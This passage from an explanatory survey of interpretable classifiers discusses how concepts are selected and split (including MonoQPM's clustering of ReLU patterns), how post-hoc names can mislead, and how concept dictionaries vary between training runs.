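After selection, Stammer and colleagues train the head on the first few concepts in the order they were discovered, varying the number at random so that the head learns to predict from any number of them. For an easy photograph, the model can then stop adding concepts once it is confident enough. They report accuracy close to the teacher's on six image and two text datasets, with about a tenth as many concepts as similar methods need.

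A shorter list of concepts is easier to inspect, but parts of the procedure favour concepts that already identify the class. For tasks with many classes, selection can begin with one class-specific concept per class, which resembles the identity head. Builders can also train the autoencoder further to preserve the teacher's outputs, which may make its concepts more like the labels. The concepts can still be meaningful, but a short list is weaker evidence of transparency when builders use either option.

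### Splitting mixed features

Some features respond to several unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity. In a QPM, whose class scores are sums of at most five features, one of a western gull's features might also respond to car bonnets, so every gull would add points to some car's score. MonoQPM divides such features after training. Norrenbrock and colleagues collect the images that activate a feature and record which ReLU units inside the backbone are on or off for each image. They reduce each image's pattern to a single number and cluster the numbers. Each cluster becomes a separate concept, and classes are linked only to the concepts they show.

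In a test on a mixture of the CUB birds and a collection of car photographs, MonoQPM correctly separated every feature that had responded to both into bird concepts and car concepts. This is a fairly easy case, because the compression step uses the class labels to separate classes, and every class is either a bird or a car.

On ImageNet, a more demanding test, Norrenbrock and colleagues had MonoQPM and the original QPM each output a set of labels instead of one, with the sets just large enough to contain the right label 88 per cent of the time. MonoQPM's sets were on average 66 per cent as large, which suggests that splitting the features removed many of the points wrongly given to unlikely classes.

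MonoQPM uses information from inside the backbone, but only to tell different computations apart. Two clusters of on-off patterns show that the network reaches the same feature by two different routes, but not what either route calculates.

### Names given after training

Researchers built readable heads to avoid post-hoc explanation, but Norrenbrock and colleagues call MonoQPM a "post-hoc transformation". Gao and colleagues also class sparse autoencoders as post-hoc tools, because they only approximate a network's activations. But in FaCT the approximation replaces the original activations, so the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output and meet Gao and colleagues' test for an intrinsic method. Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a model doesn't apply to FaCT's sums.

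It does apply, in part, to the names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried an existing tool for naming units on six of FaCT's concepts and kept the best of its top three suggestions for each. The concept for balls was named "balls", but the one they describe as limbs was named "flexible", and the one for a person in a sports shirt was named "rugby". A concept's name doesn't change its contribution to the "volleyball" score, so the explanation would still be causally faithful. But it would no longer be semantically faithful, because a user who read that "flexible" had raised the score would misunderstand the decision.

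Another drawback of choosing the nearest word, as Discover-then-Name does, is that every concept gets a name, even one that corresponds to nothing a person would recognise. Wittenmayer and colleagues found that the method works well for general concepts but fails for finer ones, and they improve it by adding the vectors of a concept's parents before looking for a name. In their test, people described concepts in one or two words without seeing CFM's names. The descriptions were closer to CFM's names than to names drawn at random, which is an easy standard to meet.

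The dictionary can also vary between training runs. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, notes that when researchers retrain an autoencoder on a language model from a different random start, only some of its features reappear. Shani argues that concepts found after training therefore have the weakest guarantee of being real, and that builders should design concepts into the model. This variation matters less for a model like FaCT than for a post-hoc analysis, because a different dictionary would produce a different model that still computed its output from its own concepts. It matters more to anyone who wants to know which concepts the original backbone used.

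Designed concepts can also have misleading names, as with the concept bottlenecks that inferred a bird's tail colour from the rest of its body. But a name chosen in advance can be checked on any photographs, whereas a name chosen afterwards has to be tested on new ones because it was picked to fit the photographs that suggested it. Stammer and colleagues recommend editing images to find out whether a concept follows colour or shape, then having a person review the results, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. For example, changing the colour of a crest in an image would show whether the crest score responds to colour, but it would not explain the layers that compute the score.
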